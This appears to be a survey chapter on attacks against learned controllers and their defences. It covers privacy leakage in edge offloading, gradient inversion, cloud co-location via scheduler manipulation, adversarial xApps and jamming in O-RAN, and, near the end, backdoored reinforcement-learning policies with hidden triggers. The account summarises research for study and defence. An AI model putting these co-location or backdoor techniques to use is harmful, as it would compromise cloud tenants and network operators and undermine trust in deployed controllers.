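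The simplest such procedure is randomised response. Suppose a device always has a task and would normally send it only when the channel is good. With probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) it follows this rule, and otherwise it does the opposite. At ε = 1 it follows the rule 73% of the time, so it is e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely to send when the channel is good as when it is bad. A server with no other information can guess the state of the channel correctly at most 73% of the time, even if it knows the procedure and has unlimited computing power.

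With this privacy protection, 27% of the device's decisions are wrong. Using the energy figures from the start of this section, that raises average consumption from 0.75 to 0.95 J per task. Running every task locally takes 1 J per task and reveals nothing about the channel to the server, so the protection removes most of the energy saving from offloading.

The protection also weakens as decisions accumulate. If the channel stays the same and the device makes a fresh random choice each time, the server can take a majority vote over those choices. The vote is correct 82% of the time after three decisions, 95% after 11 and 99% after 21. This is realistic because radio conditions often persist. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues and by Ardakani and colleagues, the channel had a 95% chance of staying the same from one step to the next, so a good or bad spell lasted 20 steps on average.

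In the worst case, the ε values of separate decisions add up. To keep the total for 11 decisions at 1, the device could use an ε of only 1/11 for each, so it would follow its preference about 52% of the time. It would then use 1.11 J per task, more than if it never offloaded. Finer accounting that allows a small δ can make the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, but a device that makes a decision every second will still reach its limit quickly.

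### Noise inside a learned controller

*Differentially Private Deep Q-Learning for Pattern Privacy Preservation in MEC Offloading* (Gan, Siew and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to the training of a controller for an edge server. Five devices send tasks to the server, and the controller decides whether the server runs the next task itself or passes it to the cloud. The controller's inputs are the amount of work in the server's two queues and the number of free channels to the cloud.

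The eavesdropper, which may be one of the devices, sees only the offloading decisions. Gan and colleagues suggest that it could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, to estimate how the controller values each action. It could then infer the state of the queues, and from that the devices' usage patterns, perhaps well enough to identify one device in an anonymous group.

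The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. In ordinary training, the network adjusts each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Gan and colleagues add noise G to the values of the next actions:

y = r + γ · max[Q(s′, a′) + G(s′, a′)]

The method also adds noise to the current estimate before comparing it with the target y. The noise comes from a Gaussian process, a random function that takes similar values at similar states, so an attacker cannot remove it by averaging over nearby states. The parameter σ sets the noise's strength.

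They prove that the learned value function is differentially private if σ is large enough. The required noise increases as ε gets smaller, and it grows with the square root of the number of training steps divided by the batch size, which is the number of examples the network learns from at once. The failure probability is also slightly larger than δ, by an amount that depends on the noise. A second result limits the average error in the learned values:

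error ≤ 2√2 · σ / (√(nπ) · (1 − γ))

Here n is the number of possible states. With their discount factor of 0.98, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 states, the limit is about 0.08.

The guarantee is too narrow to prevent the eavesdropper's attack. Two inputs count as adjacent if their rewards differ by no more than a set amount, so the proof limits what the value function reveals about small differences in reward, but not what a decision reveals about the queues at that moment. The controller reads the queues directly and, once trained, chooses actions without fresh noise, so the same queues always lead to the same decision. Randomised response would vary the decision.

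In simulations averaged over ten runs, the controller with σ = 0.1 earned about as much reward as one trained without noise. At 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it learned less reliably and earned less, but still did better than a simple greedy rule. Gan and colleagues do not give the ε for any of these noise levels, and they did not test the eavesdropper. The controller with σ = 0.1 may therefore perform well but provide very little privacy.

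### What a finished policy reveals about its training

A trained controller can also leak information about the place where it learned. Pan, Wang and colleagues first noticed this in a simulated robot that had learned to cross a room (*How You Act Tells a Lot*, 2019). When they removed all the obstacles, the robot still took the same detours. It had memorised the room, so its movements revealed the layout.

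They then tried to recover floor plans from trained policies. The attacker could query a policy for its action in any state but could not inspect its internals. The attacker also knew the reward, the possible states and actions, and some rules that every floor plan followed, such as walls being one cell thick.

The attack used a genetic algorithm. It generated random plans, worked out the best policy for each and compared those policies with the target. It kept the plans whose policies matched best, combined parts of them, made random changes and repeated the process.

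On 20 plans of 7 by 7 cells, the attack correctly identified 89.55% of cells when the policy gave only its chosen action and 95.83% when it gave a probability for every action. Each attack took 68 to 75 minutes. Random search for a similar time correctly identified 61% and 69% of cells, respectively.

In a second attack, the attacker had a list of possible environments and had to identify the one a policy was trained in. Pan and colleagues trained their own policies in each environment, recorded how well every policy performed in all of them, and trained a classifier to recognise the resulting profiles. The classifier identified the right version of a simulated robot, out of six or nine, 81% to 89% of the time, and the right road surface in a driving simulator, out of five, 94% of the time.

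Individual training records can leak too. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular sequence of states and actions was in the training data. Their attack used only the trained policy's behaviour and was right over 84% of the time for single sequences and over 97% for groups of them. The tests used three simulated robot tasks, and policies that had learned their task better leaked more.

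None of these experiments involved offloading. A similar attack on an offloading controller would try to recover how tasks arrive, queues fill and the channel changes, instead of a floor plan. If the controller was trained on one household's devices, those patterns could include the household's daily routine. An attacker with a copy of the controller could query it freely, as Pan and colleagues did.

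An eavesdropper is in a much weaker position. It sees decisions only in the situations that happen to arise, and usually doesn't know the controller's inputs at the time. Gan and colleagues cite the floor-plan attack to support their claim that an eavesdropper could infer the current queues, but that attack recovers how the environment works, and it assumes that the attacker already knows the state behind every action.

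Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to work in many environments would reveal less about any one of them, but they did not test this. The defence would suit a controller that one company trains for many customers, but not one whose advantage comes from adapting to a single user.

### Rebuilding training data from shared gradients

Federated reinforcement learning lets many devices train a shared controller without handing over their records. Each device instead sends a central server a gradient, which is computed from those records and specifies how the controller's parameters should change to fit the device's experience. The server combines the gradients, updates the controller and sends it back to the devices.

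Gradient inversion exploits this dependence. The attacker invents a training record, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the record until that gradient matches the one the device sent. In reinforcement learning, a record consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. For a value network, the gradient is

(Q(s, a) − y) · ∇Q(s, a), with y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

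The reward and the next state affect the gradient only through the single number y. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 followed by a state worth 10 gives y = 10, and so does a reward of 5.5 followed by a state worth 5. An attacker who only matches gradients may therefore reconstruct the wrong reward and next state.

*Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) narrows the choice of records by penalising implausible ones. The attack favours states close to the average, rewards within the possible range, and next states that agree with a separate model of how the environment behaves. The attacker needs the device's gradient, a copy of the shared network and a sample of similar data, which the paper limits to 0.3% of the training set. A curious server operator would already have the first two.

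Tests of the attack used three devices and a central server, and covered video games, a driving game and simulated robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack rebuilt a single record in about 17 seconds with a mean squared error of roughly one millionth. With gradients from ten records, it took 91 seconds and the error was about 250 times larger, though still small. In the video game Pong, where each state is an image, the attack often failed when the gradient covered more than three records.

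Adding enough random noise to the gradients before sending them largely stopped the attack, but it also made the trained robots perform much worse. With a noise variance of 0.00001, the attack recovered 79% to 84% of actions on three robot tasks. At 0.001, it still recovered 63% to 71%, and the robots earned 17% to 24% less reward. At 0.01, it recovered only 10% to 14%, but the robots earned 54% to 63% less reward.

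For an offloading controller, a rebuilt record would contain the amount of new data, the amount in storage and the state of the channel. The privacy rewards are meant to hide this same information from the server. A device could disguise every offloading decision and still disclose this information by taking part in training.

The records are also simple, which should help an attacker. In the simulation by Ardakani and colleagues, a device can have zero to three new tasks, zero to five stored tasks, and a good or bad channel, so there are only 48 possible states. An attacker could check each state against a gradient computed from a single record.

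Batch size helps protect the device's data. Gan and colleagues trained on batches of 64 records, and Nguyen and colleagues and Ardakani and colleagues on batches of 128, while He and Anle tested batches of no more than ten. This protection may not last, because *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks on other kinds of federated learning that already recover data from large batches and combine leaked information from many rounds of training.

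## Attackers who get placed on the same machine as their victim

An attacker who uses the same cloud provider as the victim sees less than a curious server operator, but can try to run a program on the same physical machine as the victim's program, which is called co-location. Virtual machines and containers stop the two programs from reading each other's memory directly, but they may still share the processor's caches and the memory chips.

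A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In one common attack, the attacker's program fills part of a shared cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. The pattern of slow reads shows which parts of memory the victim used, which can depend on a secret key. In another attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits change in a neighbouring row. *REPTTACK* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that ready-made code exists for such attacks, so reaching the victim's machine can be the harder part.

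The scheduler decides who shares a machine, so the attacker has to influence the scheduler. *Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into four steps. The attacker first submits trial workloads to learn how the scheduler behaves, then submits attack workloads designed to land beside the victim. The third step is to check whether any of them did, for example by probing the network or measuring interference in the cache. The attacker then begins the attack on the cache or memory. Both studies concentrate on placement and took no data from a victim. The schedulers they attacked all follow rules written by people rather than behaviour learned from data.

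### How a scheduler filters and scores machines

Kubernetes, OpenStack and several other systems choose a machine for each program in two stages. They first filter out every machine that lacks the free capacity the program needs or fails one of the customer's requirements. They then score the remaining machines by free capacity and how well they match the customer's preferences, and place the program on the machine with the highest score.

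Customers express many of these wishes as affinity rules, which refer to labels on machines and programs. A rule can require a machine with a graphics processor, prefer one in a certain region, or keep two programs on separate machines.

Suppose a cluster has five machines, with free-capacity scores of 6 for A, 5 for B, 4 for C, 9 for D and 8 for E. Only A, B and C have a graphics processor. B also has a fast disk, which adds five points to its score for a customer who prefers one. A victim that requires a graphics processor and prefers a fast disk goes to B, which scores 10 against 6 for A and 4 for C.

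The victim's program then uses some of B's capacity, which lowers B's free-capacity score to 3. If an attacker submits a small program with no affinity rules, it goes to D. With the victim's rules, the same program goes to B, which still scores 8 to A's 6.

### Copying the victim's requirements

In Repttack, short for replication attack, the attacker copies the victim's affinity rules and requests as little processor time and memory as possible, so that the filter does not reject the victim's machine for lack of room. If the attacker submits several programs, the attacker gives them all a private label and a rule that keeps programs with that label on different machines.

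The attacker needs no special access but must know or guess the victim's rules. Fang and colleagues consider this realistic because many customers run well-known software with predictable needs. In their experiments the attacker copied the rules exactly, so the results show what a well-informed attacker can do.

The first simulation used a cluster of 100 machines, with ten randomly generated programs arriving in each of 1,000 rounds. A 16-fold change in the processor capacity, memory or disk space that customers could request moved the co-location rate by no more than 5%. Affinity rules mattered much more, and the rate generally rose as customers used more of them.

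Fang and colleagues then ran a real 40-machine Kubernetes cluster on CloudLab, a research testbed. They randomly labelled the machines with features such as processor and disk type. In one set of tests, they submitted 800 programs, of which 200 were victims. Summarising both clusters, they report co-location rates of up to 50% with one attack program and up to 80% with five when the machines differ from one another. But their detailed cluster results include a rate of 60% with one program, in a test where customers used many affinity rules. A single attack program did worst when customers used no affinity rules, and the attacker then needed more programs to reach a similar rate.

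### Why five copies are not five independent chances

If each of n attack programs has an independent probability p of landing on the victim's machine, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If programs are placed at random on 100 machines, each has a 1% chance of landing on the victim's machine. An attacker who submits five programs has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one there, and would need to submit 161 to reach 80%. Fang and colleagues expect a provider to notice and stop a customer who submits that many at once, so an attack that needs only five is more worrying.

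At p = 50%, however, the formula gives 97% for five programs, well above Repttack's 80%. The comparison is rough because the two peak rates may come from different settings, but a shortfall makes sense. Identical requests are subject to the same rules in nearly the same cluster, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a scheduler sent every copy to the right machine for half of all victims and to the wrong one for the other half, the success rate would be 50% no matter how many copies the attacker submitted.

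In the five-machine example, if the victim uses so much of B that B's free-capacity score falls to 0, B scores 5 overall and A scores 6. The attacker's first copy goes to A, and so does the second, because a small program barely changes A's score. The private label forces the second copy off A and onto B, where the victim is running. In the simulation, attacks with several programs had a co-location rate around 20% to 30% higher with the private label than without it.

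The label cannot help if the victim has filled B, because the filter then removes B for every copy. In the Kubernetes tests, the co-location rate rose quickly with the first few programs and then levelled off below 100%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the cluster's state had changed between the victim's placement and the attacker's.

### Attacks on serverless clouds

In a serverless cloud, the customer uploads a function and the provider decides where to run it each time a request arrives. The customer has little direct control over placement, so Shao and colleagues look for patterns in how the scheduler places functions. Many of these patterns exist to avoid cold starts, the delays that occur when a machine has to prepare a function before running it.

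The method tests for these habits in three phases. The attacker first calls one function repeatedly to see whether it stays on the same machine and whether it spreads to others under heavy load. After the provider shuts the function down, the attacker alternates calls to it and an identical function with another name. This shows whether a function returns to its old machine and whether one account's functions stay together. Finally, the attacker tries versions that need different software packages or data.

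Shao and colleagues then designed attacks for four schedulers and tested them in a simulated cluster of 1,000 machines.

| Scheduler | How it places functions | Attack | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWhisk, an open-source platform | Uses a hash of the function to choose a list of machines, then tries them in order | Deploy many functions under different names | Success rises with the number of functions |
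| Helper, modelled on Google Cloud Run | Starts on one machine and adds others under load | Call one function in bursts | More calls help only slightly; using many functions works better |
| PASch, a research design | Sends functions that need the same large package to the same machine | Copy the victim's packages | Success approaches 100% |
| Random | Picks any machine | Submit many calls or functions | Every method tried works about equally well |

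The attacker has to identify the scheduler correctly. When Shao and colleagues tried attacks on schedulers other than the ones the attacks were designed for, four of the nine combinations never succeeded, no matter how many functions the attacker deployed.

They also built the four schedulers into a 50-machine CloudLab cluster and ran each experiment for three to six hours. Under most schedulers, a fairly small number of attack functions shared machines with about half of the victim's placements. Attacks that scattered functions widely were wasteful because, except under random scheduling, usually fewer than 10% of the attacker's placements landed on a machine with the victim.

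Their most important test used Microsoft's Azure Functions, a live commercial service. Each function read a processor counter to calculate when its machine had last started. Two functions that reported almost the same machine start time were probably on the same machine. At about 100 calls a second, a function spread to at most four machines, so the researchers created 64 separate applications, each with one function, from one attacker account and called them in bursts.

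The 64 functions covered 230 machines on average, or about 3.6 each. In all five runs, at least one shared a machine with the victim's function, and on average 1.8 copies of the victim's function were exposed. The Azure experiments cost the attacker less than $25 in total.

The victim was a second account belonging to the researchers, and its function also reported its machine's start time. A real victim would not do this, so a real attacker would need another way to recognise the right machine among 230. Shao and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft, which did not class them as a vulnerability because it already has defences against side-channel attacks such as cache timing. Those defences may well stop data theft, but in the test, placement itself offered little protection.

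### Randomised placement and migration

Repttack depends on predictable placement, so Fang and colleagues tried making the scheduler more random. Their modified filter skips each label check with a small probability, so some machines that do not meet the customer's requirements get through. When the probability was 5%, the simulated co-location rate fell from 50% to around 10%. However, only about 55% of programs landed on a machine that met all their requirements, and the average program had 1.19 of its roughly five affinity rules broken. A provider could safely skip only rules that affect speed, since a program that needs a particular kind of processor will not run without it.

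The defence was weaker against attackers who submitted several programs, and the scheduler would have to skip more checks to compensate. Completely random placement has the same weakness in a more serious form. It stops an attacker from aiming at one machine but gives every new placement another chance of meeting the victim. If victim and attacker each make a independent placements on N machines, the expected number of machines that host both at some point is

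N · [1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵃ]²

If an attacker and a victim are each placed at random 100 times across 1,000 machines, they will share about nine machines on average. A busy function in a serverless cloud could reach 100 placements quickly. Shao and colleagues conclude that fully random placement is unsafe and recommend adding a limited amount of randomness to a scheduler that otherwise reuses machines.

Moving programs to other machines after placement can also backfire by helping the attacker. Fang and colleagues simulated migration and counted an attack as successful if the victim spent more than 80% of its lifetime on the same machine as an attack program. When the scheduler moved programs only to machines that met the customers' requirements, more frequent migration raised the success rate, because victim and attacker kept moving among the same few machines. Allowing moves to any machine lowered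 the success rate but violated those requirements.

### Separating customers

Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip, which keeps each customer on as few machines as possible. It first looks for a machine that already runs one of the customer's functions and has room for another. If there is none, it chooses the machine with the fewest different customers. An attacker who deploys many functions from one account therefore reaches few machines, and needs more accounts to reach more.

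They compared it with Helper in a simulated cluster of 100 machines, averaging 1,000 runs for each setting.

| Attacker accounts | Success against Helper | Success against Double-Dip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 20.3% |
| 30 | 100% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 30.6% |

Double-Dip caused little slowdown. On the 50-machine cluster, with 50 customers and 5,000 requests, the share of requests that avoided a cold start differed by 0.39% from Helper's. But a provider that gives accounts away freely would lose much of the protection, which depends on how hard accounts are to open. Double-Dip is also less able to keep customers apart when they far outnumber the machines.

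A later simulation appears to show even better results. *Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) modelled 512 machines and 200 ordinary customers, and found no co-location under Double-Dip. Random placement had the highest co-location rate and caused the most cold starts. However, *Kumo* describes Double-Dip as avoiding machines that recently ran the same customer's functions, whereas the original design seeks them out, so the result may come from a different rule. The simulated attacker also had only one account.

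Keeping customers apart can also leave machines partly empty. *How to hide your VM from the big bad wolf?* (Lindemann, 2023) uses real cloud workload data to compare how well placement strategies resist co-location and use resources. One of these is a new strategy based on the proportion of known users on each server. *Co-location Resistant Strategy with Full Resources Optimization* proposes accepting slower start-up of virtual machines instead of lower utilisation.

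Dedicated hardware prevents co-location with other customers, but it is much more expensive. Shao and colleagues estimated the cost of a service that handles 30 million requests a year, each using one processor core for 200 milliseconds. On AWS, it would cost $17.18 a month as a serverless function and at least $323.28 on a dedicated machine. On Azure, the figures are $33.30 and $444.03. The service would keep a single core busy only 19% of the time on average, so the customer would mostly be paying for idle capacity. Dedicated machines make more sense for a large, steady workload with valuable secrets. Another option is protected hardware, which encrypts a program's memory, but the program still runs on a shared machine.

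### Would a learned scheduler be harder to steer?

Two recent Kubernetes schedulers show how much an attacker's influence over placement depends on the scheduler's inputs. *A Kubernetes custom scheduler based on reinforcement learning for compute-intensive pods* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score each machine from six inputs: its processor use, memory use, health, uptime, number of running pods (the units in which Kubernetes places programs), and that number as a share of the maximum. None of these inputs describes the new pod, so copying the victim's preferences would not change the scores. A customer can influence them only by running programs that change the load on a machine.

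One version of this scheduler, SDQN-n, could nevertheless make co-location easier. Its reward encourages it to pack new pods onto two machines so that the operator can switch others off. In four of five runs by Zhou and colleagues with 50 pods and four machines, two machines together received at least 43 pods. When the split was 25 and 25, two pods picked at random had a 49% chance of sharing a machine, compared with 32% in the first run with the default Kubernetes scheduler. An attacker would gain from this packing without knowing anything about the victim. Operators have a reason to want it because it saves resources, with average processor use falling from 30.87% to 22.35%.

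Customers have more influence over Agentic-Kube (Hamzeh, 2026), a scheduler tested on eight Google cloud machines and in simulations of up to 1,000. Three learned controllers, for cost, fault tolerance and balanced use of resources, vote on where to place each pod. Their inputs include the pod's processor and memory requests, its priority and a label for its service, all of which the customer supplies. The ordinary Kubernetes filters run first, so an attacker who copied the victim's strict requirements would still narrow the choice of machines.

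After filtering, most of these inputs have little effect. Each controller calculates the value of placing a pod on machine n as

Q(s, n) = ψ(s) + φ(hₙ)

Here s describes the whole cluster and the new pod's requests and priority, while hₙ describes machine n. The first term is the same for every machine, so it cannot change their ranking. According to this formula, requesting more memory can rule out machines that are too small but cannot change the ranking of the suitable ones.

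The service label affects the ranking because hₙ records whether the machine already runs a pod with the same label. The fault-tolerance controller loses a point whenever it puts two pods with the same label on one machine, so an attacker who copied the victim's label would tend to be placed on a different machine from the victim. Giving all the attack pods their own label would instead encourage the scheduler to spread them out, much as the private label does in Repttack. Because the trained controllers always choose the machine with the highest value, identical requests in an unchanged cluster get the same placement, which helps an attacker who learns from trial submissions.

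Attackers may find it harder to influence where a learned scheduler places their workloads by stating preferences, but easier to do so by exploiting the scheduler's other habits. No published experiment appears to have tested a co-location attack on a reinforcement-learning scheduler. Robustness tests of two learned schedulers, DeepRM and Decima, concern false readings instead.

The closest evidence is an attack on PARIS, a research system that uses supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. PARIS measures how a program uses the processor, memory, disk and network, then predicts which machine configuration will suit it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning-Based Resource Provisioning Systems* (Nazari, Makrani and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack, called Cloak & Co-locate, in which a malicious program imitates the victim's resource use. The attacker first submits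 many programs, records the configurations PARIS chooses, and trains neural networks that predicted those choices with 92.7% accuracy. A second program then adds load until the combined measurements resemble the victim's. In one example, this raised the similarity to 78%.

After co-location, the second program keeps adjusting the load so that the system does not detect the attack and move the malicious program away. It uses a method similar to the fast gradient sign method, with the attacker's neural networks as a substitute for PARIS. The changes can be large, unlike changes to an image that must still look normal to a person, but the program can only add load and cannot hide the resources the attack itself uses.

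Nazari and colleagues give no co-location rate. *Security Threats in Cloud Rooted from Machine Learning-Based Resource Provisioning Systems* (Makrani, Sayadi and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks on 20 victim applications but reported their effectiveness only as one to three stars. The test cluster also favoured the attacker. It had 40 machines of 12 types, with two to six of each, so a program that was assigned the same configuration as the victim could land on only a few machines. A large cloud may have thousands of identical machines, and imitating the victim's resource use would not show the attacker which one the victim was on.

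## Attacks on learned controllers in mobile networks

A mobile base station decides many times a second how to divide limited radio capacity among phones, cars and sensors, and how densely to pack data into each signal. Equipment makers traditionally built the software for these decisions into their own products. An open radio access network, or O-RAN, splits the base station into parts from different suppliers and lets outside programs make some of the decisions. Those programs often use machine learning, and they give attackers several new ways into the network. The evidence for such attacks so far comes from simulations and small laboratory networks, not from an operator's live service.

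### Controllers, xApps and the shared database

O-RAN has two controllers that work at different speeds. The non-real-time controller handles jobs that take longer than a second, such as training models and setting policies. The near-real-time controller responds within 10 milliseconds to one second. It hosts xApps, which are control programs that third parties can supply. One xApp might steer phones between cells while another detects interference.

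xApps share a database inside the near-real-time controller. The base station sends in measurements such as data rates, signal quality and the share of data blocks that arrive with errors. Each xApp reads the records it needs and sends a decision back to the base station. In the open-source version of O-RAN, xApps can also write to the database and change what is already there.

A main job of learned controllers is to divide capacity among slices. A typical network has a broadband slice for uses such as video, a low-latency slice for traffic that must arrive quickly and reliably, and a sensor slice for large numbers of simple devices. The base station's capacity comes in resource blocks, each a small portion of the radio spectrum, and the slicing controller decides which requests receive them.

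A malicious xApp is a compromised component that the operator chose to install. It starts out next to its victim, with direct access to the victim's inputs, whereas an attacker in a shared cloud does not. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications, warns that a malicious xApp could locate users, change the priority of slices or disrupt service. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) also records an attack that uses the near-real-time controller to send users' traffic to a dead end.

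Attackers elsewhere in the network can corrupt the same database. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes false measurements that enter through the link from the base station or come from large groups of compromised phones. The motive may be commercial. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* cites a study in which a malicious cell on a network shared by several operators reports false measurements to get more than its fair share of capacity.

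### One xApp misleads another

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate one xApp attacking another through the database, but they measured the effect on a simulated mobile network. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) then carried out the attack over the air, using a testbed with a base station, a computer acting as a phone, a jammer, and a server for the near-real-time controller.

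The victim xApp detects interference. The base station uses the highest data rate available when the xApp finds none, and otherwise adapts the rate to the conditions. The xApp is a neural network trained on labelled examples, not through reinforcement learning. Chiejina and colleagues built one version that reads images of the radio spectrum and another that reads four measurements over 15 time windows.

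The malicious xApp changes the latest record so that a jammed channel looks clear. It computes the change with the fast gradient sign method or a five-step variant, using complete knowledge of the victim's model. With the largest changes that Chiejina and colleagues tested, the image version's accuracy fell from 98% to 0%, and the measurement version's fell from 97.9% to 3.7%.

They then sent data from the phone for 180 seconds and switched on the jammer halfway through. Because the victim xApp missed the interference, the base station kept using a data rate too high for the jammed channel, so throughput fell and more data blocks arrived with errors. The one-step attack did slightly more damage than the five-step one, even though more steps usually produce a stronger attack. Chiejina and colleagues attribute this to speed, since the malicious xApp has to change the newest record before the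 victim reads it.

Their defence is distillation, which trains one neural network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A classifier gives each possible answer i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how confident the probabilities look. With scores of 4 and 0, the classifier gives the first answer a probability of 98% at T = 1 but only 60% at T = 10. The teacher trains at a high temperature, so its outputs show how close each example is to the other answer. Training the student on these softer outputs is meant to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input.

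Distillation restored accuracy to 96% for images and 98.3% for measurements, and throughput returned to about normal. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, helped less. However, Chiejina and colleagues tested only the two gradient attacks and left others to future work, including Carlini and Wagner's, which had already defeated distillation in image recognition.

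The attacker in Chiejina and colleagues' study may also know more than a real one would. They argue that O-RAN's openness makes complete knowledge of the victim's model realistic, but a vendor may sell its xApp as a closed program, which would force the attacker to rely on a substitute model.

### Jamming that corrupts the reward

*How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a base station that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, to assign resource blocks to requests from 30 devices. When the controller successfully serves a request, it receives a reward equal to the request's priority weight, which is between 1 and 5. If a jammer blocks the transmission, the controller receives no reward.

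The jammer is a second Q-learning agent. It senses which blocks are free, chooses up to a fixed number to jam, and listens for the short message that a device sends when a transmission fails. It can recognise this message by its timing and length, without decoding it. Each failure the jammer causes counts as a reward, so it learns which blocks the base station is likely to use next.

The damage can outlast the jamming because the controller stores what it has learned. After each action, the controller in this study moves its estimate of that action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Suppose one allocation has an estimated value of 3 and the next best has 2, ignoring future rewards. Each jammed attempt returns a reward of 0, which reduces the first estimate by a tenth. After four failures it is 1.97, so the controller switches to the other allocation. The low estimate remains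 after the jamming stops, and the controller can correct it only by trying the first allocation again, which it is now unlikely to do.

Shi and colleagues compared the learned jammer with a greedy one, which accounts only for the immediate effect, and a random one. Each attacked for 10,000 time slots, or 2.3 seconds. Without an attack, the controller's average reward was 3.032 per slot. The table shows the largest shortfall in that average, measured from the moment the jamming stopped, for a base station with 11 blocks.

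| Most blocks jammed at once | Learned jammer | Greedy jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | 59% | 52% | 49% |
| 3 | 65% | 56% | 60% |
| 4 | 66% | 59% | 68% |
| 5 | 90% | 58% | 75% |

The greedy jammer gained little from a larger budget because its choices were predictable and the controller learned to avoid them.

Shi and colleagues measured performance as an average over the previous 1,000 slots. By this measure, the controller took 2,038 slots, or about half a second, to return to normal after the strongest attack, which overstates the lasting damage. Even a controller that recovered instantly would seem to need about 1,000 slots, because the average would still include part of the attack. Its averaged shortfall would shrink steadily from 2.714 to zero and add up to about 1,357. The reported total is 1,410, and the difference is only what the controller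 normally earns in 17 slots. The mechanism for lasting damage is sound, but this experiment provides little evidence that the damage is large.

Shi and colleagues propose three defences. The controller can stop learning when its average reward drops by 10%, choose at random among good allocations, or have devices send their failure messages on blocks that the jammer isn't watching. With two of five blocks jammed, combining all three defences reduced the total loss by 23%. With one block jammed, the combination was slightly worse than no defence.

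#### Broken service guarantees

*Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* uses a similar jammer in a simulation with a deep Q-network. An average reward can hide which users suffer, so the paper counts how often each slice breaks its guarantee. To meet the guarantee, a slice must achieve a minimum average data rate and a minimum share of successful requests over the last 20 time slots.

| Slice | Blocks needed | Chance of a request in each slot | Share of requests that must succeed |
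|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Low-latency | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Sensors | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The jammer can block five resource blocks at a time. It could use all five against the broadband slice, but it learned to attack the low-latency and sensor slices together, which takes only four. Those two slices then missed their guarantees at similarly high rates, while the broadband slice was largely unaffected.

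The low-latency guarantee is particularly fragile. The low-latency slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so one failure lowers its success rate to 87.5%, below the required 95%. A jammer that blocked one request every 20 slots could violate the guarantee almost continuously.

After the jamming stopped, the broadband slice recovered before the other two. The controller's reward eventually returned to the level of a controller that had never been jammed. Some of the delay comes from the guarantee, because a failed request counts against a slice for 20 slots no matter how well the controller performs.

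The simulation is also an easy test for the controller. The base station has 11 blocks and the three slices together need nine, so a fixed rule could serve every request without running out. A controller that had to choose between slices might recover more slowly.

#### When the jamming doesn't stop

Suspending learning keeps false rewards out of the controller, but the jammer can still block transmissions. Salehi, Zhou and colleagues tested this defence in simulation in *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It worked reasonably well against a constant jammer but did little against a learned one, which halved throughput and increased delay by 60%.

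Their experienced controllers also pass what they have learned to new ones to speed up training. If jamming has distorted an experienced controller's estimates, the new one inherits the errors, so an attack on one base station can affect another.

Salehi and colleagues, some of whom work at the equipment maker Ericsson, propose using a second antenna as a decoy. It transmits on unused blocks so that the jammer wastes its power on them. They report 80% more throughput than under attack, which would restore about 90% of the normal level. They also report 70% less delay than under attack, but that would be about half the delay before the attack, so the delay figures probably come from different settings. The defence needs extra power and fails if the jammer can predict which blocks the base station will really use.

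### Policies with a hidden trigger

The training attacks in *TrojDRL* produce a backdoored policy, which behaves normally until the attacker's chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its inputs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that mobile operators are exposed because good controllers are expensive to train, so there is a growing market for ready-made ones. The buyer often receives a closed program that it can run but not inspect or retrain. According to *ORAN-DEFEND*, Lacava and colleagues showed on a real O-RAN testbed that such a backdoor is practical.

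Uddin and colleagues clean the controller's inputs instead of repairing the controller. Their method records normal operation in a trusted setting, finds how the measurements usually vary together, and removes anything in new inputs that does not fit those patterns. For example, if signal quality and data rate always rise and fall by equal amounts, the method removes a trigger that raises one and lowers the other, but not one that raises both.

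Uddin and colleagues tested the defence on recorded O-RAN data, where it restored normal performance against four types of backdoor. But in those tests they used only triggers confined to the kind of variation that the defence removes. When they allowed triggers that resembled normal variation, the defence weakened, and its detector eventually did no better than chance. An attacker who knows how the network normally behaves would choose a trigger that resembles normal variation.

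#### Searching for the trigger

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger before an attacker can use it. In its O-RAN simulation, the backdoored controller assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The trigger is a sequence of signals from one malicious phone, so the attacker doesn't need access to the network's software once the operator has installed the controller.

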